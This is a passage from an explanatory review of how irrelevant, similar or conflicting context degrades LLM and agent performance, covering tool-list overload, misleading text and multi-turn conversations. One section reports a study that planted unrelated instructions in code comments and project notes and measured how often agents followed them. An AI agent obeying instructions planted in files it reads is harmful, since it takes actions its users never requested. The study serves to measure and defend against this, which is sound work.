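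The similar tools may also have made the model worse at filling in arguments. When it chose the right tool, its argument score fell from 29.9 with one tool to 22.6 with four similar ones added. Only 16 fewer of the 400 requests ended in a fully correct call, a much smaller effect than on tool choice, because the model usually got the arguments wrong anyway. Some of the "wrong" choices may also have been reasonable, since a search for the most similar tools can return near-duplicates.

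HumanMCP similarly found that Gemini had more trouble choosing from a list of likely candidates than from an equally long list of mostly random tools. When Laddha and colleagues gave Gemini the correct tool and nine random ones, it chose correctly 98.4% of the time. When they instead gave it the ten tools that a search program ranked as closest to each request, the correct one was on the list 87.6% of the time. Gemini chose it in 76% of all cases, or about 87% of those in which it was available.

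The same experiment shows that with 2,000 tools, the number of tools or the length of their definitions does harm in addition to their similarity. Gemini scored 65% with all of them in the prompt and 76% with the short list, even though the short list left out the correct tool in one case out of eight. Both lists contained the close matches, so the gain must have come from removing many less similar tools.

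### A mathematical test with mixed results

In *TOOLMATH*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) separately varied the number of distractor tools and their similarity to the correct ones. They turned the steps of solved mathematics problems into more than 12,000 small programs that a model could call. Each problem came with the tools needed to solve it, plus 5, 10, 20 or 50 distractors at five levels of similarity. At the lowest level, the distractors were random tools from other areas of mathematics, and at the highest, they were tools whose descriptions shared keywords with the correct ones.

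Adding more distractors did little harm to GPT-4o-mini's accuracy. At the highest level of similarity, it solved 81% of three-step problems with five distractors and 82% with fifty. On four-step problems, the figures were 78% and 85%. Some other groups of problems were too small to show a trend.

To test the effect of similarity, Choi and colleagues took the problems each model had solved with only the correct tools, added distractors, and counted how many it still solved. Between the lowest and highest similarity levels, Qwen2.5-7B's share fell from 94.3% to 86.9%, GPT-4o-mini's stayed near 90%, and Llama 3 8B's rose from 66.1% to 73.0%.

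These shares can overstate the harm, because a model may fail a problem on a second attempt even if nothing has changed. In one comparison, five distractors from the same area of mathematics raised Qwen's overall accuracy from 59.6% to 60.6%, though the model no longer solved some problems it had solved before.

The results probably differ from those of Shen and colleagues because the tasks differ. A similar mathematical tool may work as well as the correct one, and a model can often do the calculation itself. GPT-4o-mini still solved 49.8% of the problems with only distractor tools, compared with 57.9% with the correct tools. Choosing a similar tool does more damage when the agent needs to book something and the tool can only search for it.

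### How many tools to show

A developer who shortens the list has to balance two risks. A long list makes the choice harder, but a short one may leave out the tool the agent needs. Repantis and colleagues measured both, using 370 functions from the Berkeley leaderboard. A keyword search ranked all the functions for each request, and a small program decided how far down the ranking to go. In training, the program earned a reward of

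log₂(*N*/*K*)

when its list of *K* functions out of *N* included the correct one, and nothing otherwise. With 370 functions, a successful list of one earns 8.5 points, a list of five earns 6.2 and a list of fifty earns 2.9. The program therefore had a reason to keep the list short unless searching further was likely to find the correct function.

They then gave the lists to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had to choose exactly one function for each of 120 requests.

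| List | Average length | Correct function on the list | Chosen when on the list | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top result only | 1.0 | 65.0% | 100.0% | 65.0% |
| Length set by the program | 2.2 | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| Top five | 5.0 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

Claude chose better from the program's shorter lists than from the top-five lists, 93.1% against 87.1%, a result Repantis and colleagues emphasize. But those percentages cover different requests, because the top-five lists included the correct function on more of the difficult ones, where a wrong choice is more likely. The fairest comparison is on the 78 requests where the search ranked the correct function first, since all the lists contained it. Claude succeeded on 96.2% of these with the program's lists and 94.9% with the top-five lists, a difference of about one request. Overall, Claude did slightly better with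 the top-five lists.

Many of Claude's mistakes may not have mattered in practice. The pool contained functions named `calc_area_triangle` and `calculate_triangle_area`, and the test accepted only one as correct. Even a better model can't reliably pick the accepted one, so the developer has to merge the duplicates or write descriptions that distinguish them.

### Searching for tools on demand

A search program can shorten the list of tools. In *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026), a search over 121 tools from five MCP servers put the right tool among the top three 97.1% of the time and cut the tokens spent on tools by 99.6%. Laddha and colleagues tested three search methods on a harder task, finding the right tool among 2,000. The best method put it in the top ten 87.6% of the time and raised Gemini's score from 65% to 76%. The worst, a keyword search, found it only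 61% of the time and lowered Gemini's score to 59%.

Search programs remove the tools unrelated to the request and keep those that resemble one another. If similar tools cause most of the confusion, a short list can still cause nearly as much as the full one.

Suresh Babu and Iyer found that choosing tools with a poor search could do more harm than showing a model a long list of them. They gave four models 102 tasks involving calendars, email and files, with 100 invented tools. The average success rate was 83% when the models saw all 100 tools at every step, 72% when a keyword search cut the list to ten, and 61% when it cut the list to five. Keyword search works less well on multistep tasks because the tool needed next may share few words with the request.

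The paper's own filter used descriptions of what each tool required and produced to find the shortest route to the goal. It then showed the model only the next tool on that route, which raised success to 99%. This result is weak evidence about how models handle unnecessary tools, because the filter had already done most of the planning. The filter also needed an explicit goal and an accurate description of every tool, which real agents often lack.

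Another option is to give the model a search tool and let it look for other tools as it works. Unlike a single search based on the user's request, this lets the model search again if the first results don't include what it needs, and search separately for each step. *ComplexMCP* includes a version of this, and *MCP-Zero* (2025) uses a similar approach, with the agent requesting tools repeatedly during a task. Claude Code also loads only the names of external tools at first.

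### Whether stronger models are less affected

Completion rates in Suresh Babu and Iyer's experiment varied widely around the 83% average. With all 100 tools in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed 48% of the tasks and Amazon's Nova 2 Pro Preview 83%, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Nova 2 Lite completed every one. The Claude results suggest that greater capability helps, but Amazon's smaller model did better than its larger one. Nova 2 Lite also averaged 1.1 wrong tool calls per task, so its perfect completion rate doesn't mean it always chose well.

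Choi and colleagues tested newer models, each with five distractors from the same area of mathematics. The table also shows how often each model called any tool.

| Model | Accuracy, correct tools only | Accuracy, with distractors | Used a tool, correct tools only | Used a tool, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.2% | 99.2% | 3.9% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.2% | 99.0% | 5.4% | 18.9% |
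| Claude 4.6 | 98.4% | 97.8% | 65.6% | 67.8% |

GPT-5 was unaffected mostly because it ignored the tools and solved the problems itself. Gemini used tools more than three times as often when distractors were present, but its accuracy barely changed. Claude's result is more informative because it used tools on about two thirds of the problems and still lost only 0.6 points. But five moderately similar tools are a mild test, and the problems were too easy for these models to show much harm. Megagon's *When Strong LLMs Fail at Tool Use* reports that strong models often become brittle on harder tasks with several dependent calls, as complexity and interference increase.

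A strong model also did worse with more tools in a more realistic setting. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that operate a computer by clicking, typing and calling tools. Normally, a search step showed the agent only the tools relevant to the application it was using. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given all 158 tools instead, its success rate fell from 20.5% to 15.5%, a difference of about 18 tasks out of 361. Shuffling the order of the filtered tools had also moved the score by 2.2 points, so part of the fall may be noise.

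The whole fall came from tasks where tools could help. Success on those tasks dropped from 24.9% to 18.0%. Jia and colleagues think the long list made the agent less inclined to use tools. If so, the failure doesn't quite fit Breunig's definition, in which the model uses the superfluous material. But their measure of tool use counts only tasks that the agent completed successfully with a tool. That share fell from 20.4% to 12.4%, which could also happen if the agent called tools just as often but chose the wrong ones. The agent also took fewer steps on average, 8.8 instead of 11.4, so it may sometimes have stopped too early.

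## Context confusion from irrelevant text

Besides tool definitions, an agent collects other irrelevant text, such as web pages about the wrong subject, files it opened by mistake and messages left over from earlier tasks. Breunig thought this text does harm because the model "has to pay attention to" whatever is in its context. He added that large models, especially those that reason before answering, were getting better at ignoring irrelevant text.

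In ordinary attention, every earlier token that the model's design doesn't mask gets some weight, even if it is irrelevant. The model scores each token, then turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, which divides exp(score) for each token by the sum of exp(score) over all tokens. Since exp is never zero, none of these weights is zero. But an irrelevant token's weight may be far too small to change the answer. Whether irrelevant text changes the answer depends on the model and the kind of text.

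### Three kinds of unhelpful text

Researchers use the words "irrelevant" and "distractor" for quite different things. In one of its tests, the company Chroma used the question "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" The answer, to write every week, is somewhere in a long document. The rest of the document might contain any of these sentences.

| Kind of text | How it relates to the question | Example |
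|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | It is about something else | The ferry to the island leaves at nine. |
| Related but unhelpful | It shares the topic but offers no answer | My college classmate and I took the same writing course. |
| Misleading | It offers a wrong answer that nearly fits | My college professor's best tip was to write every day. |

The misleading example paraphrases one of Chroma's sentences, and the other two are invented. A misleading sentence can be true and consistent with the right answer. The professor and the classmate, for example, may both have given good advice. The model only has to overlook one word to give the wrong reply, whereas the ferry sentence contains nothing it could mistake for an answer.

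### Words in the context become more likely

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran the simplest test of Breunig's premise in *Llama See, Llama Do*. They asked models what color mangoes are on the inside and recorded the probability of every possible next token. Before the question, they inserted a related statement (bananas are white inside), an irrelevant one (the capital of Canada is Ottawa), a random word ("Promotion") or a false statement (bananas are green inside).

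Niu and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters. In all five, a word became a more likely answer simply because it had appeared in the context, even if it was a random word. They call this effect contextual entrainment. It often made a word 10 to 100 times as likely, but such words usually started with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, so most remained unlikely answers.

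In a test on capital cities, irrelevant text made a wrong answer much more likely without changing the model's top answer. With no text before the question, Llama 3.1 8B ranked a distracting city 1,757th on average among possible next tokens. When a sentence mentioning that city came before the question, the city ranked 38th. The correct capital stayed first, but its lead over the distracting city, measured in logits (the model's raw scores for next tokens), fell from 10.76 to 7.69. The odds between two tokens are exp(lead), so the odds in favor of the correct capital fell from about 47,000 to 1 to about 2,200 to 1.

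False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. "Japan is in Africa" did more to promote "Africa" as the location of Greece than "Japan is in Asia" did to promote "Asia". The false statement was about Japan, so it didn't conflict with the correct answer for Greece.

Some "distracting" text helped models answer correctly. Llama's top completions for "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football", but after a sentence about Russians speaking Russian, it answered "Spanish". A developer who deletes everything that doesn't contain the answer may therefore delete useful hints. Random and irrelevant text made the right answer slightly less likely in every model except the instruction-tuned Llama.

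Niu and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave each of the model's 1,024 heads an on-off switch, and trained the switches to increase the right answer's lead over the distracting one while turning off as few heads as possible. For capital cities, this identified 36 heads. Turning them off moved the distracting city from 38th place to 1,290th on questions that the search hadn't used, even though the distracting sentence was still in the prompt. Accuracy in arithmetic, spelling correction and translation fell by at most three points.

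So a small part of the model produces most of the effect, and the model can process a word in its context without becoming more likely to output it. But turning off heads isn't a general cure for confusion, because each type of fact had its own set, from 30 heads for national languages to 110 for companies' products. An agent also has to copy file names and IDs from its context, and tests of arithmetic and translation are weak evidence of whether it could still do so with those heads off.

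Irrelevant text can also do harm without suggesting a wrong answer. *Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) tested this with the model Gemma 2 9B. The model read that someone was holding a fishing rod and saw a bank, then had to say whether the bank was a geographical feature. Adding up to five random sentences around the clue sharply reduced accuracy. Lepori and colleagues explain this as a problem of timing. A model processes text in successive layers, and it has to connect "bank" with the fishing rod before the middle layers, where the meaning of "bank" is passed to the question. In their account, the random sentences delay that connection. When the researchers blocked attention to these sentences in the early layers, accuracy rose, but blocking it in the later layers made no difference. This result is roughly what Breunig's premise would predict.

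### Chroma's misleading sentences

Chroma's *Context Rot* report tested misleading text on stronger models and much longer inputs. Its 18 models included versions of Claude 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. The researchers hid the answer to a question in a collection of Paul Graham's essays or of research papers, at eight input lengths. They also wrote four misleading sentences and added none, one or all of them to the input. A few sentences hardly change the length of a long input, so the comparison nearly controls for length.

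One misleading sentence in the input lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the harm increased as the input got longer. Some of the sentences did more harm than others. Claude models tended to reply that they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models were the most likely to confidently give a wrong one.

Chroma also varied the rest of the input:

- Shuffling the sentences of the surrounding text raised average accuracy in all 18 models. The words and the length stayed the same, so something about coherent prose made the search harder, though the researchers couldn't say what.
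- When the answer's wording was less similar to the question's, accuracy fell faster as the input grew.
- An answer on a different topic from the surrounding text was easier to find in the essays but hardly any easier in the research papers.
- On 306 questions about past conversations, every model did better with about 300 tokens of relevant excerpts than with the full history of about 113,000 tokens. This comparison combines the effects of length, distraction and the need to search.
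- Models also made more mistakes when copying longer runs of a repeated word with one different word among them. The output grew along with the input here, so there was more to get wrong.

The test of misleading sentences used only one question for each collection, with four handwritten sentences. Chroma also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells search infrastructure for AI, which developers are more likely to buy if they believe that long prompts are unreliable. It published its code, so others can check the results.

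Some models can ignore irrelevant prose almost completely. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) inserted invented facts into condensed versions of Balzac's novels and asked models about them. With their context windows full, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 99% of the direct questions correctly at a million tokens, and DeepSeek V3.2 did equally well at 128,000. GPT-5 mini scored 89% at 272,000 tokens, and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 68% at 175,000. All four were given text from the same source, so how much it harmed their answers depended on the model. But the researchers didn't add near-miss answers like Chroma's, which would have made the test harder.

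### Why more candidates can mean more mistakes

Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical account in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*. They use "context poisoning" to mean a loss of accuracy when someone adds text that leaves the right answer unchanged. This is closer to Breunig's context confusion, because the model doesn't have to make an error beforehand or keep referring to one.

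They picture a model that finds the right passage in a single attention step. Most distractors match the question poorly, but the best match among a thousand will usually be closer than the best among ten. They make four assumptions:

- One passage contains the answer, and its attention score is at most γ.
- The scores of *N* distractors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
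- Softmax turns the scores into shares of attention. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how strongly it favors high scores.
- If the right passage's share is below a threshold ρ, the model answers correctly no more often than a base rate a₀, such as the rate for guessing.

A distractor can then hold the right passage's share down to ρ or less by itself if its score reaches

b = γ + τ ln((1 − ρ)/ρ).

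The chance that one distractor stays below *b* is Φ(b/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance that all *N* do is that number to the power *N*. If even one reaches *b*, accuracy is at best the base rate. This gives the theorem's upper limit on accuracy:

A ≤ a₀ + (1 − a₀) Φ(b/σ)ᴺ.

For example, suppose the right passage scores 3, σ and τ are both 1, and the model needs half of its attention on that passage, so *b* is also 3. Suppose also that the model answers correctly 20% of the time when it misses the passage.

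| Number of distractors | Average score of the best one | Right passage's share against that one alone | Upper limit on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 81% | 99% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 62% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 44% | 41% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 30% | 20% |

The average distractor scores 0 in every row, but the highest-scoring one overtakes the right passage between 100 and 1,000 distractors. The right passage would have to score 4.2 to keep the limit at 90% with 10,000 distractors. In general, its score has to grow about as fast as σ√(2 ln *N*). Actual accuracy could be much lower than the limit, because the theorem includes only the highest-scoring distractor. If we include the weights of all 100 distractors in the second row, the right passage gets only about 11% of the attention.

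*N* is the number of passages that seriously compete with the right one, so *N* may be tiny even in a very long document. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why blank space also lowered accuracy in Du and colleagues' experiments.

Ghaffari and colleagues checked their assumptions on two small models and found that the scores weren't normally distributed and, with 100 distractors, weren't independent. They note that the highest scores were still close to √(2 ln *N*). For Llama 3 8B with 100 distractors, the highest score was 2.96 and the formula predicts 3.04. But the formula is only a rough approximation when *N* is this small. The highest of 100 independent normal draws would average 2.51, so the close match is partly luck.

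One of their experiments seems to show that a few decoys greatly reduce accuracy, but the model may have had no way to identify the right answer. Gemma 3 4B always found a secret code among up to 400 sentences of ordinary filler. The researchers then replaced some of 50 distractor sentences with decoys worded exactly like the right sentence but containing a different number. If only the number differed, nothing in the text identified the right code, and the model could only guess. Its accuracy, measured over 15 trials at each point, was about what guessing would produce.

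| Number of decoys | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy | 100% | 67% | 33% | 40% | 7% | 13% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Expected from guessing | 100% | 50% | 33% | 25% | 17% | 9% | 5% | 3% | 2% |

Another of their experiments is fairer because the question has a findable answer. The model had to look up a fact about a fictional character, such as the name of Stannis Baratheon's castle, among 300 records totalling about 20,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 made no mistakes when the other records were about unrelated objects. When those records used the same sentence pattern for other characters, Claude's accuracy fell to 88.9% and GPT-4.1's to 96.7%. Only Claude's drop was statistically significant, and it came from four errors in 36 questions. When the other characters also shared the target character's surname, Claude made no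 mistakes. Closer matches should do more harm if the theory is right, so this result doesn't fit it. However, more than a third of Claude's calls failed for technical reasons, and the differences may be noise.

### How little misleading text it takes

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) provide better evidence for this kind of competition in *THE FIRST DROP OF INK*. They kept the context at a fixed length, up to 128,000 tokens, and changed only the mixture of passages in it. "Hard" passages were Wikipedia texts that matched the question in a keyword search but didn't contain the answer. The others were either random Wikipedia passages or a few sentences, such as "The grass is green," repeated over and over.

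Accuracy usually fell steeply when hard passages replaced the first 10% of the filler, and much more slowly after that. On one set of general-knowledge questions, that first 10% caused 58% of Qwen2.5 7B's total drop in accuracy. If every hard passage did equal harm, it would have caused only 10% of the drop.

Gao and colleagues also measured the attention scores in Llama 3.1 8B, using the heads that find relevant passages. The right passage outscored the repeated filler by roughly 7 to 10 points and the hard passages by only 2 or 3. The average difference between these two margins was 5.83. Because softmax is exponential, each hard token gets about exp(5.83) ≈ 340 times the weight of a filler token. If a tenth of the distracting text is hard, its share of the attention that goes to distractors is

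(0.1 × 340) / (0.1 × 340 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 97%.

The first few hard passages therefore take nearly all the attention that distractors can get, and later ones mostly draw attention away from other distractors. Since length stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the content of related text does harm. It also means that Breunig's premise is misleading about ordinary filler, which gets only a little attention.

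### Irrelevant material in agents' tasks

Each task in these experiments is a single question with one correct answer, while an agent takes many steps. An agent may correct a mistake by searching again or running a test, but it can also act on the wrong text and create new material that misleads it further. So we can't predict how often agents will fail from the accuracy losses in question answering.

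*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) included tasks closer to agents' work. The researchers added three kinds of distractors to 11 tests, two of which required using tools. "Hard negatives" are distractors made to resemble useful material. The scores below are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a thinking model.

| Added text | Mean of the 11 tests | First tool test | Second tool test |
|---|---|---|---|
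| None | 80.2 | 74.8 | 52.0 |
| Random documents | 74.2 | 70.4 | 40.0 |
| Random chat | 67.3 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Hard negatives | 57.0 | 25.2 | 44.0 |

Lee and colleagues report a drop of 38.3% with hard negatives, but their averages match a harmonic mean, which gives low scores extra weight. The ordinary mean drops by 29%. Thinking evidently didn't make the model immune to distractors. Distractors didn't have to resemble useful material to do harm, since random chat lowered the score on the first tool test by nearly 35 points. On the second tool test, hard negatives did less damage than either kind of random text. The added text also made the prompts longer, so its content may not explain the whole loss.

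Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, tested full agents. They adapted programming and system-administration tasks by moving a necessary detail from the user's request to somewhere the agent would probably look, such as a code comment, and putting an unrelated instruction beside it. In one task, the agent had to recover a damaged database. A note contained an explanation of what was wrong with the file and an instruction to save the operating system's kernel version.

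All ten models ran in the same harness. Claude Opus 4.7 ignored 94% of the unrelated instructions it encountered, compared with 27% for GPT-5.5 and 12% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other seven models ignored between 24% and 52%. Greater ability doesn't explain Claude's result, because GPT-5.5 solved slightly more of the original tasks (73%, compared with Claude's 70%).

As in question answering, related material was harder to ignore. The open model MiniMax M2.7 ignored 88% of instructions unrelated to the task, 68% of those that fitted only the surrounding files and 50% of those tailored to the task. In two open models, putting an instruction next to the useful detail made the agent 9 to 19 percentage points more likely to follow it.

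This only partly matches context confusion. The agents used superfluous content, but they often also completed the user's task, so the harm was an extra action that nobody had requested. An agent might also have good reason to follow a note in a project's files, since such notes often contain rules it should obey. GPT-5.5 solved 62% of the adapted tasks, down from 73% of the originals, but the adapted requests also left out information the agent needed. Mavali and colleagues didn't run the same tasks with the useful detail and no distractor, so we can't tell how much of the drop the unrelated instructions caused.

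## Context clash: information that contradicts itself

Conflicting text is harder to handle than irrelevant text. A developer who finds irrelevant text can delete it, but conflicting passages may all be relevant even though only one can be right. Breunig's definition of context clash requires both sides of the conflict to be in the context, so it excludes counterfactual text that contradicts only what a model learned in training.

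Agents can run into at least four forms of clash. The examples below are invented.

| Conflict | Example | What usually settles it |
|---|---|---|
| New fact against old fact | A customer gives a new address, and the old one is still in an earlier message | The later statement |
| Tool result against the agent's note | The agent's notes describe a test as passing, but the test now fails | The tool result |
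| Instruction against instruction | The project's rules forbid new software packages, and the user asks for one | Who gave each instruction, and how specific it is |
| Early guess against later detail | The agent assumes that prices are in dollars, and the user then mentions euros | The user's detail |

No single rule works for all four. An agent that always followed the latest statement would use the right address but might break the project's rules. The study that Breunig cited for context clash tests only the last form, in which one side of the conflict is the model's own guess.

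### One instruction spread over several messages

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) compared models given a whole task at once with models given it bit by bit. They split each of 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into "shards", short messages that each contain one piece of information.

One example is a school mathematics problem in which a boy called Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to get 60. He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be until Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The next three messages mention his sister, the 20 snowballs an hour and the target of 60, and only the fifth mentions the melting. A model that answers after the fourth message will probably answer three hours, and this wrong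 answer stays in the conversation after the fifth message arrives.

The six kinds of task were writing Python functions, database queries and function calls, solving mathematics problems, captioning tables, and summarizing sets of about 20 documents. The researchers tested 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, under three conditions, giving the model either the original instruction, all the shards as a bulleted list in one message, or the shards one at a time. With ten runs per instruction, the experiment produced more than 200,000 conversations.

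In the split condition, GPT-4o-mini simulated the user, choosing which shard to reveal next and rewording it to fit the conversation. A program scored each answer the tested model attempted, and the conversation ended when an answer was correct or the shards ran out. The tested model was not told that more details would follow.

In the single-turn control, models received all the shards as a list in one message. They scored about 95% as high as with the original instruction, so splitting it into shards lost little information. When the same shards arrived one at a time, scores were 39% lower on average than with the original instruction, and every model did worse on every task.

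Context length explains little of this. A later version of the paper, *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), puts the total context at under 20,000 tokens for every task and usually under 8,000. The scoring favored the split condition, because a model could try an answer after each message and was scored on its best one. Warning the model that details might arrive over several messages raised scores by only about 1%.

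Splitting did no harm in a seventh task, translating a German document two sentences at a time. GPT-4o scored 40.9 this way and 35.9 when it got the whole document at once. A new sentence doesn't usually change the translation of earlier ones, whereas the melting changes the whole answer about the snowballs. Splitting therefore seems to do harm mainly when a later message makes an earlier answer wrong.

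### Aptitude and unreliability

Laban and colleagues also asked whether the models had become less able or less consistent. For each instruction, they took the scores from the ten runs and defined

aptitude = 90th percentile,
unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile.

Aptitude is roughly a model's best-case score, and unreliability is the gap between its best and worst cases. Splitting the instruction lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's best-case score fell from 83 to 71, and its worst-case from 70 to 20.

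The researchers conclude that the models can still do most of the tasks but succeed much less consistently. If so, a fresh attempt may work. But the two measures, aptitude and unreliability, also depend on the average score. Four of the six tasks have answers that are either right or wrong, and a model that solves such a problem in six runs out of ten scores 100 on both measures. A fall from near-certain to middling success will therefore show up mostly as lost reliability, whatever its cause.

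### What o3's 98.1 and 64.1 mean

Averaged over the six tasks, OpenAI's o3 achieved 98.1% of its performance with the original instruction in the single-turn control, and 64.1% in the split conversation. Breunig mistook these percentages for scores when he wrote that o3's score "dropped from 98.1 to 64.1". The table shows how they are calculated from the scores that Laban and colleagues published.

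| Task | Original instruction | Shards in one message | Shards one at a time | One message, % of original | One at a time, % of original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 86.4 | 87.2 | 53.0 | 100.9 | 61.3 |
| Database queries | 92.0 | 83.3 | 35.4 | 90.5 | 38.5 |
| Function calls | 89.8 | 91.5 | 60.2 | 101.9 | 67.0 |
| Table captions | 40.2 | 39.4 | 21.7 | 98.0 | 54.0 |
| Mathematics | 81.6 | 80.0 | 63.1 | 98.0 | 77.3 |
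| Summaries | 30.7 | 30.4 | 26.5 | 99.0 | 86.3 |
| Average | 70.1 | 68.6 | 43.3 | 98.1 | 64.1 |

The last figure, for example, is

(61.3 + 38.5 + 67.0 + 54.0 + 77.3 + 86.3) / 6 = 64.1.

o3's average score fell from 70.1 with the original instruction to 43.3 with the split one. DeepSeek-R1's figure for the control is 103.6, which would be impossible for a score out of 100.

The mistake is easy to make because the paper's caption describes these columns as averages of the performance "drops". The paper's introduction also gives an average fall from 90% to 65%, but no model averaged more than 79% over the six tasks, even with the original instructions.

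### Is this a clash at all?

Models did well when they received all the shards in a single message, so the shards must agree with one another. The later shards conflict instead with the model's premature answers. Breunig also blamed these early answers, but he called the problem confusion.

Some evidence suggests that answering too early does harm. In the programming and mathematics tasks, models averaged 30.9 when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, compared with 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. This is only a correlation, and models may answer early on problems that are harder for some other reason. Final answers in split conversations were also 20% to 300% longer than answers to the full instruction, which would make sense if models kept adding to a flawed draft.

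Two attempts at repair provide stronger evidence. In one, each message repeated all the earlier shards. In the other, the conversation went ahead as usual, then a final message told the model its answers had been wrong and listed all the shards again. The scores are averages over the four right-or-wrong tasks.

| What the model received | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
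| Shards in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Shards one at a time | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One at a time, repeating the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One at a time, with a full list at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The full list at the end raised scores by 16 to 18 points, but they remained 14 to 18 points below the control, even though the last message contained the same information. Part of the original loss therefore seems to come from scattering the information over several messages, and the rest from the earlier conversation. The wrong answers in that conversation may be to blame, but it also made the context longer.

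Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, directly tested the effect of the model's own replies. They took finished split conversations, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model answer the final message again. Over 2,973 conversations with five models, this raised the average score by only 2.7 points, whereas splitting the instruction had lowered scores by 14 to 22 points, depending on the model.

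That average is small, but it combines large gains and large losses. Removing the replies raised scores on function calls by 22.3 points and lowered them on programming by 13.3, presumably because earlier drafts of a program are often useful. DeepSeek V3.2 did 14.9 points worse without its replies. The replacement fixed 51% of the failed conversations on right-or-wrong tasks, but it made 15% of the successful ones fail.

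Li, Li and colleagues also ran a length-matched control on 264 conversations, repeating "Acknowledged" until it was as long as the original reply. The gain was 6.8 points, compared with 6.9 for the short version. So the gain came from removing the content of the replies, and shortening the context added almost nothing.

In a further test, the researchers replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where splitting had hurt the result. At least one replacement helped in 64% of these conversations. Some of those gains must be luck, because the researchers tried about six replacements per conversation. When they reran 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, only 72% came out the same way in all three runs. Still, most replacements changed nothing, which suggests that a few replies cause most of the harm.

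*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found something similar in real conversations. Replacing the model's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries, or keeping only the latest exchange, often preserved the quality of its responses. One reason is that 36.4% of the users' messages were self-contained. In other conversations, the old replies made later ones worse because the model carried over its own reasoning errors, hallucinations and stylistic habits.

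Premature answers therefore explain some of the loss, but probably not most of it. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) offers another explanation, which is that a partial request leaves the model unsure what the user wants. Its remedy is to rewrite the conversation as one complete instruction. DeepSeek-V3.2 also did badly in split conversations with thinking turned on, although thinking had prevented self-conditioning in the running-sum experiment.

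A premature answer conflicts with the details that follow, so the study fits Breunig's definition in a narrow sense. But he warned builders about agents that gather contradictory material from documents, tools and other models, and the experiment included none.

### The same test on newer models

Laban's team has since rerun the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's news report *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average drop shrank from 39% to 33%. The biggest improvement was in Python programming, where some models lost only 10% to 20%.

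Li, Li and colleagues found smaller losses. On a scale of 0 to 100, splitting the instruction lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's score by 13.7 points and Grok 4.5's by 16.4, compared with 19.3 for the much older GPT-4o. They used the same six tasks as the original study, and scores on summaries barely fell for any model.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger loss. It tested eight models on 414 of the original tasks, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and the older Llama 3.1 8B. Average accuracy fell from 91.7% with one message to 55.4% with several. This study left out the captions and summaries, and it scored only the final reply, so a correct answer earlier in the conversation didn't count.

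Something in the test setup may also have held scores down. On split database tasks, five of the eight models scored between 42% and 43%, although some were much stronger than others. On programming tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash each lost only 3 points. Recent models have apparently learned to handle instructions that arrive in pieces when they write code, perhaps because developers train them heavily on that kind of conversation.

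When the models also had to search for information, the loss was even smaller. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), a program retrieved documents to help answer questions split over several messages. GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest of the models tested but still lost an average of 5.4 points on F1, a measure of how closely an answer matches the expected one.

*ToolTurns* (2026) studied agents that use tools in longer dialogues. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 74.7% of opening requests and 68.6% of second follow-ups. But the follow-ups were different requests from the opening ones, and the model that judged the answers didn't see tool results from earlier requests, so the drop can't be attributed to the conversation itself.

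Training can also reduce the loss. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to behave in split conversations as they already did with complete instructions, and this closed much of the gap. The models evidently could already solve the tasks, as the aptitude figures had suggested.

### When users change their minds

Chen, Chen and colleagues then added real contradictions. In one of their examples, a user is buying four bags and asks for the total price. Partway through the conversation, the user proposes buying two bags instead, then either accepts or rejects the change. If the user accepts it, the right answer falls from $300 to $150. If the user rejects it, the answer stays at $300, but "two bags" is still in the context.

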